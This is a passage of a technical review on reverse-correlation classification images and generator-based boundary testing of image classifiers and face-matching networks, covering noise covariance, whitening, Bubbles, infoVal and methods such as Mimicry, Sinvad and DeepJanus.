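In their main experiment, Borji and Lin trained a small convolutional network on the MNIST digits until it classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. They then fed it a million images of white noise, with no base picture, and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. The network classified most of the noise images as 8. The averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise by eye, and they began to look like digits after about 10,000 noise images.

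To find out how much information the averages held, Borji and Lin used them as a classifier. They multiplied each test digit by each average, pixel by pixel, added up the products, and chose the digit whose average gave the highest total. This got 25.8% of the test digits right, compared with 10% for guessing, but the averages still describe very little of what a network with 99.2% accuracy does.

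Logistic regression, which scores each digit by a weighted sum of pixels, helps explain the loss. It classified 92.5% of test digits correctly. Matching digits against its weights alone gave 83.8% accuracy, but matching them against its noise averages gave only 47.6%. Some of the loss therefore occurs even when the scores are linear. With ten possible answers, the noise average for "3" reflects the weights for the other nine digits as well as the weights for 3.

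The same comparison shows why these pictures shouldn't be judged by eye. The averages from logistic regression didn't look like digits, yet they classified digits nearly twice as well as the network's recognisable ones. The accuracy figures don't support Borji and Lin's suggestion that convolutional networks may extract features the way human vision does, which they base on the networks' averages looking like digits to us.

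The method did better at finding a feature that Borji and Lin had planted. They put a small cross in the top-left corner of half of the training zeros and labelled those zeros as 1. The trained network still classified clean digits almost perfectly but classified every zero with a cross as 1. Its classification images had a strong mark where the cross had been. Averaging tends to preserve a feature like this cross, which always appears in the same place and always favours the same answer.

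### Why more trials may not be enough

Results on larger classifiers were much weaker. For networks trained on ImageNet, Borji and Lin used a million noise images of 32 by 32 pixels, with some structure taken from photographs. They used the averages to classify 50,000 real photographs. The best result, from ResNet-152, was 90 correct (0.18%), compared with the 50 (0.1%) expected from guessing. ResNet-152 assigned no noise images to 564 of its 1,000 classes, so those classes had no average. GoogLeNet put all million noise images in a single class.

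Borji and Lin expect more samples to improve these results, and for some classes they probably would. A class that never appears in a million trials probably has a true rate below three in a million. If a linear observer chose a class for one in ten million noise images, each with 3,072 values, the signal in the classification image would equal the error after about a billion trials. ResNet-152 processed a million small images in just over two minutes, so a billion would take about a day and a half. But the rate could be lower, and if noise practically never triggers a class, no feasible number of trials would help.

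More trials could do little to close the digit network's gap between 25.8% and 99.2%. With a million noise images of 784 pixels, an estimate of a linear observer's template would have almost no random error. Even for an answer that occurred once in a thousand trials, the estimate's expected correlation with the template would be about 0.97. More trials would only give a more exact average of the network's gradient over noise images, which may differ from its gradient over real digits.

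Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (*Learning visual biases from human imagination*, 2014) note that white noise in pixels is extremely unlikely to produce a natural image. A classifier that learned from photographs was not trained on such input, and its boundaries there may have little to do with how it separates ducks from rabbits. Adding weak noise to a photograph, or to a good morph near the PSE, keeps the test closer to the images of interest. Borji and Lin also got better results with noise that already contained faint digit-like structure, but some of the structure in the average may then come from the noise itself.

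White noise can still help measure a property that a network carries over to photographs. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from pictures without labels. These networks divide a picture into patches and describe each patch with a long list of numbers. White noise has no spatial structure, so any smooth pattern in these descriptions must come from the network. Lin and colleagues found a faint pattern in DINO and strong ones in DINOv2 and DINOv3.

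Lin and colleagues then checked whether the patterns mattered on real photographs. In the middle-sized DINOv3, the directions that carried the pattern were 2% of the total but held 65% of the variation between patches. After they scaled those directions down, a standard method for locating an object from the network's patch descriptions succeeded on 68.1% of photographs in one collection, up from 42.5%. They had measured the directions on a single noise image and did no retraining. The measurement on noise thus led to a large, useful change on photographs, which the ImageNet averages had failed to do. It did not produce a classification image, however, because nobody sorted the noise by an answer.

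### Revealing parts of a picture

Gosselin and Schyns developed another form of reverse correlation, called Bubbles, to study how people recognise objects. The experimenter hides most of a picture behind a mask that has soft-edged holes in random places, and records whether the observer still identifies it. After many masks, the parts that were visible more often on correct trials than on errors are the ones that helped.

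In *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification* (2018), Xu, Garrod and colleagues applied Bubbles to a ten-layer ResNet. They trained it on pictures from a 3D face generator, which let them set age, expression, viewing angle and lighting separately for each of 2,000 invented people. The network identified the person in 99% of 10.5 million new pictures.

The Bubbles test split each frontal view into five layers of detail, from fine to coarse, and showed each layer through a separate set of holes. It used ten densities, from 200 to 2,000 holes, with 12,000 trials at each. For every pixel in every layer, the analysis computed the mutual information between whether the pixel was visible and whether the network was right. If a pixel is visible half the time, and the network is right on 60% of trials when it is visible and 40% when it is hidden, the mutual information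 is 0.029 bits. Swapping the two percentages gives the same value, so the measure alone does not distinguish a helpful pixel from a harmful one.

The finest layer showed no clear features. The next layer showed details of the eyebrows and nose, the third showed the centre of the face, and the two coarsest showed the general appearance of the whole face. This matched a separate test, in which removing the finest layer from the pictures reduced accuracy only from 100% to 97%, but removing the two finest reduced it to 16%. Xu and colleagues point out that people rely on a narrower band of medium detail to recognise a face.

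A network may process a masked face differently from a whole one because masked faces are unusual pictures. Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025), in *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, encountered this problem when they compared rats with VGG-16, another image network. They trained simple linear classifiers to tell two objects apart from the activity in each of its layers. In early tests, classifiers trained without masked pictures classified every masked picture as the same object. Muratore and colleagues therefore trained them on equal numbers of masked and unmasked pictures, as the rats had also received feedback on both. The resulting maps describe these added classifiers, so they don't show how VGG-16 chooses among its own thousand labels.

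One object was a tripod with three lobes. Rats relied mainly on the tips of the lobes, and they kept using them when the object turned, moved or changed size. After the researchers reversed those changes, the important areas for any two views overlapped by about 30% on average. For VGG-16, the overlap stayed below 20% in every layer. Its important regions were mostly along the edges of the lobes and shifted more from view to view.

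Bubbles shares a limitation with noise averages. Alemi-Neissi, Baldassi and colleagues (2012), in *Information theoretic and machine learning approaches to quantify non-linear visual feature interaction*, explain that both methods treat the observer as adding up evidence from separate pixels. Each eye will seem only moderately useful if a network needs both eyes together, but also if either eye is enough, because the other is often visible. Telling these cases apart requires looking at accuracy for pairs of regions.

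### Judging the gender of a face

Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, used the same noise procedure on networks and people. They started with a face midway between the average male and average female face, and added noise made of striped patterns at five scales. Sixteen people each judged 1,000 of these pictures as male or female, and the network VGG-Face judged 20,000. VGG-Face had been trained to identify individuals, and Song and colleagues retrained it to judge gender, which it did with 98.6% accuracy.

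The starting face suited both people and VGG-Face because neither answer was rare. People classified 49.8% of the noisy pictures as male, and VGG-Face classified 58.7% as male. The correlation between their classification images was 0.73 overall. It was 0.87 and 0.76 at the two coarsest scales, but only 0.25, 0.19 and 0.11 at the three finer ones.

That drop may partly reflect random error. The noise had only 12 adjustable values at the coarsest scale and four times as many at each finer one, up to 3,072, and all of them had to be estimated from the same trials. Only 12 of the 4,092 values had a statistically significant effect on people's answers, and nine of those were at the two coarsest scales. The result is good evidence that VGG-Face and people use similar coarse features, but it doesn't establish that they use different fine ones. An experimenter could check for random error by splitting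 each observer's trials in half and correlating the two resulting images at every scale. If a person's two images don't correlate at the fine scales, neither can be expected to correlate with a network's image there.

Song and colleagues repeated the test with AlexNet, which had first learned to sort objects into 1,000 categories. After retraining, it judged gender with 89.3% accuracy, but its classification image had a correlation of −0.04 with people's. VGG-16, which has the same architecture as VGG-Face but also learned object categories first, also produced an image very different from people's, so architecture is unlikely to explain the difference. Song and colleagues conclude that a network needs experience identifying individual faces to judge gender as people do, and that AlexNet used completely different information.

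Another of their tests makes the conclusion about AlexNet less certain. They used each classification image as a template to score 26,902 real faces. The VGG-Face image separated male and female faces by 1.62 standard deviations, which would classify about 79% of them correctly if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. The image from people separated them by 1.58, and the AlexNet image by only 0.35, in the wrong direction.

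A template that ranks faces slightly backward cannot explain how AlexNet gets 89.3% of them right. AlexNet may depend on combinations of features that cancel out in the average, or it may respond to the striped noise in ways that have little to do with faces. AlexNet's classification image clearly differs from people's, but this test gives little reason to think it shows what AlexNet uses to judge a real face.

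## How much of a classification image comes from the source of the noise?

White noise varies every pixel equally and independently, so apart from random error, any pattern in a classification image must come from the observer. But white noise requires many trials. Duwell, Gurariy and Greenberg (2024), in *Optimal Noise Choice for Reverse Correlation Experiments Depends on the Base Image Features*, put the number at 5,000 to 10,000 for a good classification image, and Borji and Lin gave their networks a million noise images. Many researchers therefore use noise that has some structure, such as stripes, blobs or random settings of a generator.

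Structured noise varies in fewer directions, so it needs fewer trials. By the πd/2 rule from the previous section, signal equals random error after about 1,230 trials for a 28-by-28 image that varies equally in all 784 directions, but after about 390 if it varies equally in only 250. The averages are also easier to recognise. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* describes how putting a blurred face under the noise cut the trials per person from thousands to several hundred, but adds that the result can only be as clear as the images that went into it.

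Duwell and colleagues simulated an observer who judged the tilt of a striped patch, and needed the fewest trials when the noise resembled the patch. However, they measured quality partly by how well the classification image correlated with the patch itself, which favours patch-like noise regardless of how the observer responds.

### Features that vary by different amounts

Let S be the covariance matrix of the noise, a table of how much each pixel varies and how closely each pair of pixels varies together. For white noise, S has σ² on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. An experimenter can make Gaussian noise n with any other covariance by mixing white noise m of variance 1, using n = Lm, where L is a matrix with LLᵀ = S. As a function of m, the answer probability q has the gradient Lᵀ∇q, so the white-noise result from the previous section gives E[mq] = LᵀE[∇q]. Multiplying both sides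 by L gives E[nq] = S E[∇q], and therefore

c = S E[∇q(x + n)] / [p(1 − p)].

The raw classification image is proportional to the average gradient multiplied by S.

Suppose a network adds up two features, ear length and fur, with equal weights, and answers "rabbit" when the sum is above zero. The noise varies ear length with a variance of 9 and fur with a variance of 1, independently. The classification image is then

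c = (1.6/√10) × (9, 1) ≈ (4.5, 0.5).

In the classification image, ears appear to matter nine times as much as fur, although the network weights them equally. Ear length varies three times as widely as fur, so its correlation with the answer is three times as strong, and its deviations are also three times as large. If a network gave fur nine times the weight of ears, the two would look equally important in the image.

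The raw average still correctly describes the pictures. Those the network classified as "rabbit" had ears 4.5 units longer, on average, than those it classified as "duck", but that difference is not a measure of the network's weights.

Structured noise affects comparisons between observers even more. A person might also rely on long ears but treat fur as evidence for "duck", with weights of 1 and −1. The network's weights (1, 1) and the person's (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero. Their raw classification images point along (9, 1) and (9, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. When a network and a person produce similar classification images under structured noise, much of the agreement may therefore come from the noise.

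Correlated pixels also blur the classification image. If a network uses only one pixel, and the noise in the next pixel has the same variance and a correlation of 0.8 with it, the unused neighbour appears in the image at 80% of the used pixel's strength. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* describes this blurring in estimates of what drives a neuron. Looking at products of pixels doesn't avoid the problem. *Features and dimensions* shows, for motion-sensitive cells in flies, that the stimulus covariance also multiplies the features recovered that way.

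### Correcting for the covariance

An experimenter who knows S, or estimates it from the stimuli, can multiply the classification image by its inverse:

S⁻¹c = E[∇q(x + n)] / [p(1 − p)].

This correction, called whitening, divides 4.5 by 9 and 0.5 by 1 in the example, which gives 0.5 for both features. According to *Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* (2012), an unbiased linear estimate from correlated noise requires whitening. Borji and Lin point out that it is equivalent to a least-squares regression of the answers on the stimuli.

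Whitening also magnifies random error in features that hardly vary. If a third feature, whisker length, has the same weight as the others but a variance of only 0.01, whitening multiplies its entry in the picture by 100, along with the error in that entry. To measure a weight with a standard error of 10%, the experimenter needs about 1,500 trials for fur and about 160,000 for whiskers. Structured noise saves trials mostly by giving up precision on features like whiskers.

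A common remedy is to correct only the directions with the most variation and drop the rest. This limits the error but sets the dropped weights to zero, so a blank area may mean only that the noise hardly varied there. *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli* explains that when correlations are strong, one or a few dominant directions of variation can also interfere with tests of which features matter.

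If the variance of whisker length is zero, S has no inverse, and collecting more data will not make it possible to estimate the whisker weight. A network that ignores whiskers and one that depends heavily on them may give the same answer to every picture in the experiment. The experiment also cannot separate the weights of features that the generator always changes together. If fur increases by one unit whenever the ears lengthen by one unit, the answers depend only on the sum of the two weights, so the experiment cannot distinguish a network that uses only ears from one that uses only fur or one that uses half of each.

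Whitening is exact only if the noise is Gaussian or the observer's answer probability is a linear function of the picture. Generated pictures rarely have Gaussian pixel values. If neither condition holds, *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* finds that whitening fails even with unlimited data, and that the error grows as the observer becomes more nonlinear.

Many generators, however, start from Gaussian settings, and *Features and dimensions* suggests using such hidden variables to make more naturalistic stimuli. An experimenter could average the settings z instead of the pixels. If the settings are independent and have a variance of 1, the average needs no whitening. But it estimates the gradient of q(g(z)), which includes the generator g, so a setting that makes a large visible change will look important even if the network is only moderately sensitive to it.

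Whitening does not remove another effect of the noise. The formula averages the gradient over the noisy pictures, so two correctly whitened classification images of the same nonlinear network can differ if one comes from striped pictures and the other from static.

### Digits from digit-like noise

Borji and Lin tested structured noise on the digit network from the previous section and on two other datasets. They described each of the 60,000 training digits as a sum of 960 Gabor wavelets, which are small striped patches of different sizes and orientations. 250 combinations of these wavelets accounted for 96.1% of the variation between digits. To make a noise image, they drew a random value for each combination, within the range found in real digits, and added the combinations together in those amounts. They did the same with Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing. For CIFAR-10,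 which has colour photographs in ten categories, they used 600 combinations per colour channel.

They gave each network a million of these images and, as before, used the ten averages as templates to classify test pictures. Random guessing would get 10% right.

| Dataset | White noise | Gabor-based noise | Average training image of each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 25.8% | 35.5% | 63.1% |
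| Fashion-MNIST | not reported | 41.21% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.71% | 21.67% | 28.69% |

Structured noise improved the digit templates by about ten percentage points but made the CIFAR-10 templates slightly worse. Borji and Lin still thought the averages from structured noise looked more like their classes.

If all the noise images share some average shape, that shape will appear in all ten templates. It could make the templates look more like digits, but it can't account for the higher accuracy, because it adds the same amount to all ten scores for a test digit.

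The covariance, S, could account for the gain in accuracy. The templates appear to be plain averages, without whitening, so S strengthens the strokes that vary most between real digits. It also removes every pattern outside the 250 combinations, which leaves at least 534 of the 784 possible directions untested. Both changes would probably help a template match real digits, whatever the network had learned. An experimenter could check this without new trials by multiplying the white-noise averages by S and classifying the test digits again. If accuracy rose from 25.8% to about 35%, the covariance alone would be enough to explain the gain.

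Borji and Lin also trained two kinds of autoencoder for only two passes through the digits, so that the generated images would contain faint digits rather than perfect ones. About 100 of these images, roughly ten per digit, were enough to produce classification images, compared with about 10,000 for white noise.

Here the generator probably supplied most of the shape. If an autoencoder produced perfect digits and the network classified them all correctly, the average of the stimuli classified as "3" would be the average generated 3, and any other accurate classifier would give the same picture. Averaging the training digits in each class, with no network involved, gives templates with 63.1% accuracy (last column of the table). Making the noise more digit-like should therefore raise accuracy toward that figure, even if the pictures contain less information about the particular network. Running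 the same 100 stimuli through a very different classifier, such as one that picks the digit with the nearest average image, would show how much of each picture is specific to the first network.

### Concepts from a network's features

In a 2024 study in *Nature Communications*, researchers at Yale University used structured noise to picture hundreds of everyday concepts at once. They generated the noise with a ResNet-50 that had been robustly trained, meaning trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. One of its middle layers has 1,024 features, many of which respond to textures or parts of objects. The researchers drew random values for these features, with the same correlations as in real photographs, and adjusted an image until it produced those values. The resulting images look like dreamlike mixtures of textures and parts, with no clear object.

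One hundred people each saw 100 of these images and typed one to three things they saw in each. A word embedding linked related words, so answers such as "tree" and "forest" could support each other. The researchers then worked out which visual features went with which meanings. To picture a concept, they used the robust network again to make an image that strongly expressed the concept's features.

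Fifty new people saw each picture with two words, the correct one and a random alternative. They chose correctly 88% of the time for the 250 words that the first group had used most, and 74% of the time for 100 other common words. A random alternative makes the task fairly easy, since grass-like texture is enough to choose "grass" over "eyes". When another 50 people named the pictures without being given words to choose from, the most common answer was correct for 37 of 100 concepts.

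The researchers calculate that a recognisable concept took an average of 37 trials, compared with 20,000 for a single letter in an earlier pixel-noise experiment. But they got 37 by dividing 10,000 trials by the 270 concepts that people recognised above chance. The concepts shared all 10,000 trials, and 37 trials alone would not be enough to picture any one of them.

The researchers tested whether the robust network or the word embedding would produce a plausible tree whatever people had typed. They shuffled the answers so that each image got the words from some other image, and repeated the analysis. The resulting pictures changed greatly and varied from one shuffle to the next. Another 25 people named pictures made from the real and the shuffled answers for 45 concepts. For 35 of the concepts, they gave the correct word to the real picture more often than to any of three shuffled versions.

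The shuffled control rules out a tree that appears regardless of the network's answers, but it doesn't test whether the features in the picture have the right proportions. In the two-feature example, shuffling the answers would reduce both entries to about zero, while the real answers would give 4.5 and 0.5. The classification image would pass the control and still exaggerate the importance of ears ninefold. Shuffling also keeps the same stimuli, so it can't reveal a feature that the robust network never varied.

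The Yale analysis included whitening and kept the combinations of features that held 90% of the variation, but it then converted the results back to the network's original features. If that step restored the original variances, as the description suggests, it also reintroduced S. This matters little for showing what people typically see as a tree, but more for showing which features they depend on.

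The researchers also ran the robust network through the experiment as a participant, using its three most probable labels for each image as its answers. The concepts it produced were often harder to recognise than people's. The researchers then split each set of data in half and correlated the recovered features. The correlation was 0.56 between the two halves of the human data, 0.85 between the two halves of the network's data, and only 0.46 to 0.49 between people and the network. If people and the network had the same underlying features and differed only by random error, that last correlation should have been about 0.69 (the square root of 0.56 × 0.85).

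So people's pictures were not just copies of what the network had learned, even though the network made every stimulus. Some of the difference may arise because people could type any word, and their two most common were "grass" and "sky", whereas the network had to choose from the thousand ImageNet labels. The remaining similarity is also hard to interpret, because both sets of pictures used the same features with the same covariance, which can make pictures from unrelated observers look alike.

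### Pictures from random answers

Reverse correlation always produces a picture, even when someone presses keys at random. Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, warn that researchers can easily see meaning in such a picture, and that independent raters can make the same mistake. Structured noise makes the mistake more likely. When answers are random, the error left in the average has a covariance proportional to S, the covariance of the noise, so error from digit-like noise contains digit-like strokes. Standard software then stretches the average to the contrast range of the base image, which can make a tiny error look strong.

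*Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure* (Cone, 2020) addresses false positives in a popular design where one group of people produces the pictures and a second group rates them. If two pictures differ only by chance, more raters will only measure that difference more precisely.

Brinkman and colleagues proposed a test called infoVal. It uses the length of the classification image, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Consistent answers select similar noise and give a longer average than random answers do. The experimenter simulates 10,000 participants who answer the same trials at random, and computes

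infoVal = (observed length − median simulated length) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of the simulated lengths from their own median. A value above 1.96 counts as evidence of signal. Older pixel and cluster tests show where in the picture the signal lies, but they require choices about smoothing and thresholds.

In *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019) objected that the published code omitted the constant 1.4826 and measured length incorrectly. Schmitz, Rougier and colleagues later withdrew the first objection in an erratum, because the software already applied the constant, and found that the second made little difference. In their corrected simulation of 1,000 trials, 4.1% of participants who answered purely at random scored above 1.96. The test detected 97% of participants who answered at random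 on 62.5% of trials, but only 55.5% of those who did so on 75%.

Real participants often fail to produce a picture with an infoVal above the threshold of 1.96. Brinkman and colleagues had 151 people choose the more male or more female of two noisy faces 1,000 times. Only 68% of those in the laboratory and 54% of those online produced a picture above the threshold. Pictures with higher infoVals were more repeatable when the same people did the task again.

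A high infoVal is less informative for a deterministic network than for a human participant. The network's responses are never random, so with enough trials almost any dependence on the noise will give a significant result, even one unrelated to ducks or rabbits. The test can also miss a real effect of a feature like whiskers, because the norm of the classification image depends mostly on the features that the noise varies most.

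The simulated participants must also give each answer as often as the network does. In Borji and Lin's clothing experiment, the network labelled 484,047 of the million Gabor-based images as bags and only three as sandals. The random error in an average of three images is about 400 times as large as in an average of half a million. A test that assumed equally common answers would therefore show overwhelming evidence of signal in the sandal picture, even if the three images were chosen at random.

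## Do continua locate boundaries better than variations sampled from a generator?

A stimulus continuum shows where a network changes its answer along one path. With the same generator, an experimenter could instead make many random variations of a duck picture and count how many the network no longer calls "duck", or let a program keep altering the picture until the label changes. Both methods measure something other than a PSE, so they are hard to compare fairly with a continuum.

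### What each method estimates

Generator-sampled perturbations are variations that a generator produces from random noise or a changed prompt, with no ordered scale of steps. If z is the latent setting for a duck picture and e is random noise, they estimate a failure rate:

r = P(the top label of g(z + e) is not "duck").

The standard error of a failure rate r estimated from N samples is √(r(1 − r)/N). If none of the N samples fails, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. The rate depends on the generator as well as the network. If the generator seldom puts ducks on sand, the network's failures on sand will hardly affect r. But the main advantage of random samples is that nobody has to think of testing sand in advance.

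An experimenter can change the prompt and compare accuracy on the two resulting sets of pictures, such as "a picture of a duck" and "a picture of a duck in heavy snow". Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) point out in *CNS-Bench* that this method makes the snow either present or absent, and that the second prompt can also change the layout of the picture, so a failure may not be due to the snow.

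A guided search looks for a counterfactual image, an altered version of a picture that makes the classifier change its answer. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, describe the usual search as a minimisation problem. In slightly more general notation, it is to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ ∈ M,

where x is the original, x′ the altered picture, d a distance and M the set of realistic images. A generator helps to keep the search inside M. When Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, searched over raw pixels, they got pictures that looked like static, but searching a generator's latent space gave realistic ones.

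In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) list three requirements for a counterfactual: the prediction changes, the alteration is small, and the result looks plausible. An adversarial example, which changes the label through alterations that people can't see, meets the first two. Any search that minimises distance therefore risks finding one. Paiton and colleagues found that an ordinary network has nearby boundaries in dozens of directions where the change is invisible. The distance to a counterfactual is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, because a better search might find a closer crossing.

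### Seven halvings or a hundred samples

Suppose a duck–rabbit continuum runs from a = 0 to a = 1 and crosses the boundary once, and an experimenter wants a picture within 0.005 of the crossing. A random value of a has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being that close, so random sampling takes 100 draws on average to find such a picture, and 299 draws to have a 95% chance of finding one. Bisection needs nine predictions, one at each end of the continuum and seven to halve the interval repeatedly. The final interval is 1/128, or about 0.0078, wide, so its midpoint is within 0.004 of the crossing.

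Random draws can also bracket the crossing, between the highest draw labeled "duck" and the lowest labeled "rabbit". It would take about 255 draws for that bracket to be as narrow, on average, as the continuum's.

In a full latent space, random samples are even less efficient at reaching a particular boundary. StyleGAN, a widely used image generator, starts from a list of 512 numbers. If an experimenter adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number, the step is about 22.6σ long but typically covers only about σ in any given direction. The picture may therefore change a lot while barely approaching the boundary with "rabbit".

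If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance D, the failure rate is

r = Φ(−D/σ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t. A failure rate of 1% then means D = 2.33σ. But one failure in 100 samples is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%, which puts D between 1.6σ and 3.5σ. Seven halvings of a line 5σ long, pointed straight at the boundary, would give D to within 0.04σ.

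That calculation assumes the experimenter knows which endpoints to choose. Suppose a network labels 2% of a generator's ducks "goose", all of them on sand. A morph from a duck on a pond to a rabbit on a pond will never reveal these errors, however finely the experimenter bisects it. A hundred randomly sampled ducks have an 87% chance of including at least one.

### Mimicry, Sinvad and DeepJanus

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) compares guided interpolation with two less directed methods. Its tool, Mimicry, uses a version of StyleGAN that describes an image in layers. The early layers mainly control shape and viewpoint, the middle ones texture, and the last ones colour. Mimicry generates an image of one class and takes the tested network's second most probable class for that image as the target. It generates an image of the target class,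 then mixes the two descriptions, with a separate weight for each layer. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights until the network gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities. Because the weights vary separately, the images don't form a single ordered series, and there is no PSE.

Kang and colleagues' method, Sinvad, uses an autoencoder to turn a test image into a latent code. It adds random noise to the code, then keeps and recombines the variants that move closer to the search goal. DeepJanus redraws an image as outlines with movable control points and searches for pairs of similar pictures that the network labels differently.

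The comparison used handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes. Every classifier was a WideResNet-50-2. Each method searched for ten boundary images per class, using at most 15,000 predictions per image. DeepJanus could not run on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because it has no outline model for such photographs.

For each dataset, about 20 people looked at ten images from each method and selected every class they recognised. The table gives percentages in the order Mimicry / Sinvad / DeepJanus. An image has "escaped" if its original class is no longer among the network's two most probable classes.

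| Dataset | People recognised some class | People recognised the original class | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5 / 79.0 / 83.0 | 46.0 / 36.0 / 69.0 | 0 / 1 / 2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.4 / 75.7 / 81.6 | 41.7 / 27.2 / 26.6 | 0 / 5 / 13 |
| SVHN | 86.5 / 67.3 / 79.0 | 24.0 / 13.4 / 32.8 | 1 / 23 / 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3 / 58.9 / – | 47.0 / 25.5 / – | 0 / 30 / – |
| ImageNet | 71.1 / 70.7 / – | 18.8 / 24.3 / – | 7 / 59 / – |

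Mimicry's images were also closer to the boundary, and the difference was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with Sinvad on MNIST, seven of the eight in total. But Weißl and colleagues measured this distance as the gap between the network's output probabilities and a 50–50 split. Probabilities of 60% and 40% give a distance of 0.14, and complete certainty gives 0.71. If a network goes from 99% to 1% over an invisible change in the picture, an image with a 90–10 split is extremely close to the boundary, even though its distance on this measure is large. Mimicry also had an advantage on this measure because it searches directly for equal probabilities.

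A tester looking for errors wants people to keep seeing the original class, but a high percentage for that class isn't necessarily better for mapping a boundary. On MNIST, people recognised the original digit in 69% of judgements of DeepJanus's images and the target digit in only 9%. For Mimicry, the figures were 46% and 42%. DeepJanus seems to have found mostly errors, meaning images that people read correctly but the network doesn't. Mimicry's images may lie where both people and the network are undecided, although the same averages would result if half of its images clearly showed one digit and half the other.

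On ImageNet, people recognised some class in 71% of judgements of Mimicry's images, but recognised one of the two intended classes in only 25%. So in almost half of the judgements, they saw only animals other than the two the network was supposed to be undecided between. Weißl and colleagues suggest that people recognised an intended class slightly more often in Sinvad's images (31%) because Sinvad mostly blurs real photographs, which leaves enough detail to identify the original animal. With only ten images per method, a difference this small may not be meaningful.

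This comparison did not isolate the effect of interpolation, because the methods also differed in their generators, starting images, search procedures and whether they aimed for a particular class. Sinvad stopped early on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so it used far less of its budget there. Mimicry took about 413 seconds per 15,000 steps on ImageNet, compared with 8 for Sinvad. StyleGAN's sharper pictures might explain much of Mimicry's higher validity. A better test would give a random-noise search the same StyleGAN, starting images and number of predictions.

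### Two directions in one generator

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, removed some of these differences by using the same StyleGAN models and classifiers for both of their methods. One method mixes an image's latent code with the code of a rival class, and uses binary search to find the smallest mixture that changes the label. The other uses truncation, which moves a code w toward the generator's average code w̄:

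w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 the picture stays the same, and lower values make it more typical. The method lowers ψ in steps until the label changes. Both methods follow ordered lines, so the study compares two directions rather than comparing lines with random samples.

Two people judged whether each resulting image still showed its original class. If it did, the network had made an error. The table gives the number of confirmed errors per 100 starting seeds.

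| Dataset | Mixing, no truncation | Mixing, best fixed ψ | Mixing, ψ adapted to each seed | Truncation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.2 | 4.4 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.3 | 6.1 | 13.0 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 5.1 | 6.0 |

The abstract's claim that mixing finds more errors than truncation does not hold on Fashion-MNIST, where truncation alone found twice as many errors as any kind of mixing. Mixing's best setting did find more on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but truncation alone found more than mixing without truncation on all three datasets. Moving directly toward a rival class is therefore not always the quickest way to find an error.

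The generator setting ψ also had a large effect on validity. On MNIST, the two judges accepted 11 of 25 mixed images at ψ = 1 and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6. The images also became more alike, with their average LPIPS distance falling from 0.194 to 0.152.

### Face matching with lines, random steps and searches

Mecke, Buschek and colleagues (2024) came closer to a fair comparison in *Exploring the Lands Between* by showing several kinds of generated pictures to the same models and the same people. They studied face-matching models, which decide that two photographs show the same person if the distance between the model's descriptions of the two faces is below a threshold.

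Mecke and colleagues generated 40 faces with StyleGAN2 and paired each with other generated faces. Some of these were 25%, 50% or 75% of the way to another face, and some were a short random step from the original. Others came from a search that altered an unrelated face until Dlib, one of the matching models, scored it as similar to the original. A hundred people each rated 112 pairs, with ten people rating each pair. The table shows how often people and two of the models classified a pair as the same person.

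| Second face | Latent distance | People | Dlib | FaceNet512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way to another face | 34 | 59% | 88% | 64% |
| Random step, medium | 38 | 53% | 88% | 65% |
| Random step, long | 57 | 34% | 72% | 50% |
| 50% of the way to another face | 68 | 13% | 35% | 23% |
| Unrelated face | 136 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Best result of the search | 280 | 31% | 99% | 70% |

The first two rows are almost identical. At about the same latent distance, steps toward another face and steps in random directions gave nearly the same estimate of how often people and models disagree.

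The interpolated faces allow an estimate of where each observer changes its answer. Drawing straight lines between the tested steps puts the 50% point at 30% of the way for people, 34% for FaceNet512, 37% for VGG-Face, 43% for Dlib and 19% for OpenFace, a stricter model. Three steps are too few for accurate PSEs, but Dlib accepted more pairs than people did at all three, so it is fairly clear that Dlib changes its answer later than people do. An operator could shift any model's 50% point by changing its threshold.

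The search revealed a weakness in Dlib that neither kind of step did. The search's best results were farther from the original in latent space than unrelated faces were, yet Dlib accepted 99% of them, while people accepted 31%. The pairs that Dlib most overrated were mainly of children, although nobody had set out to test children. Part of this weakness seems specific to Dlib, because the other three models accepted between 22% and 70% of the same pairs.

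### Adding snow by degrees

To find out how much snow a classifier can tolerate, an experimenter needs a nuisance continuum. Dünkel and colleagues built a large set of these for CNS-Bench using LoRA sliders, whose trained weights they added to the weights θ of Stable Diffusion 2.0:

θ* = θ + s · θ_slider.

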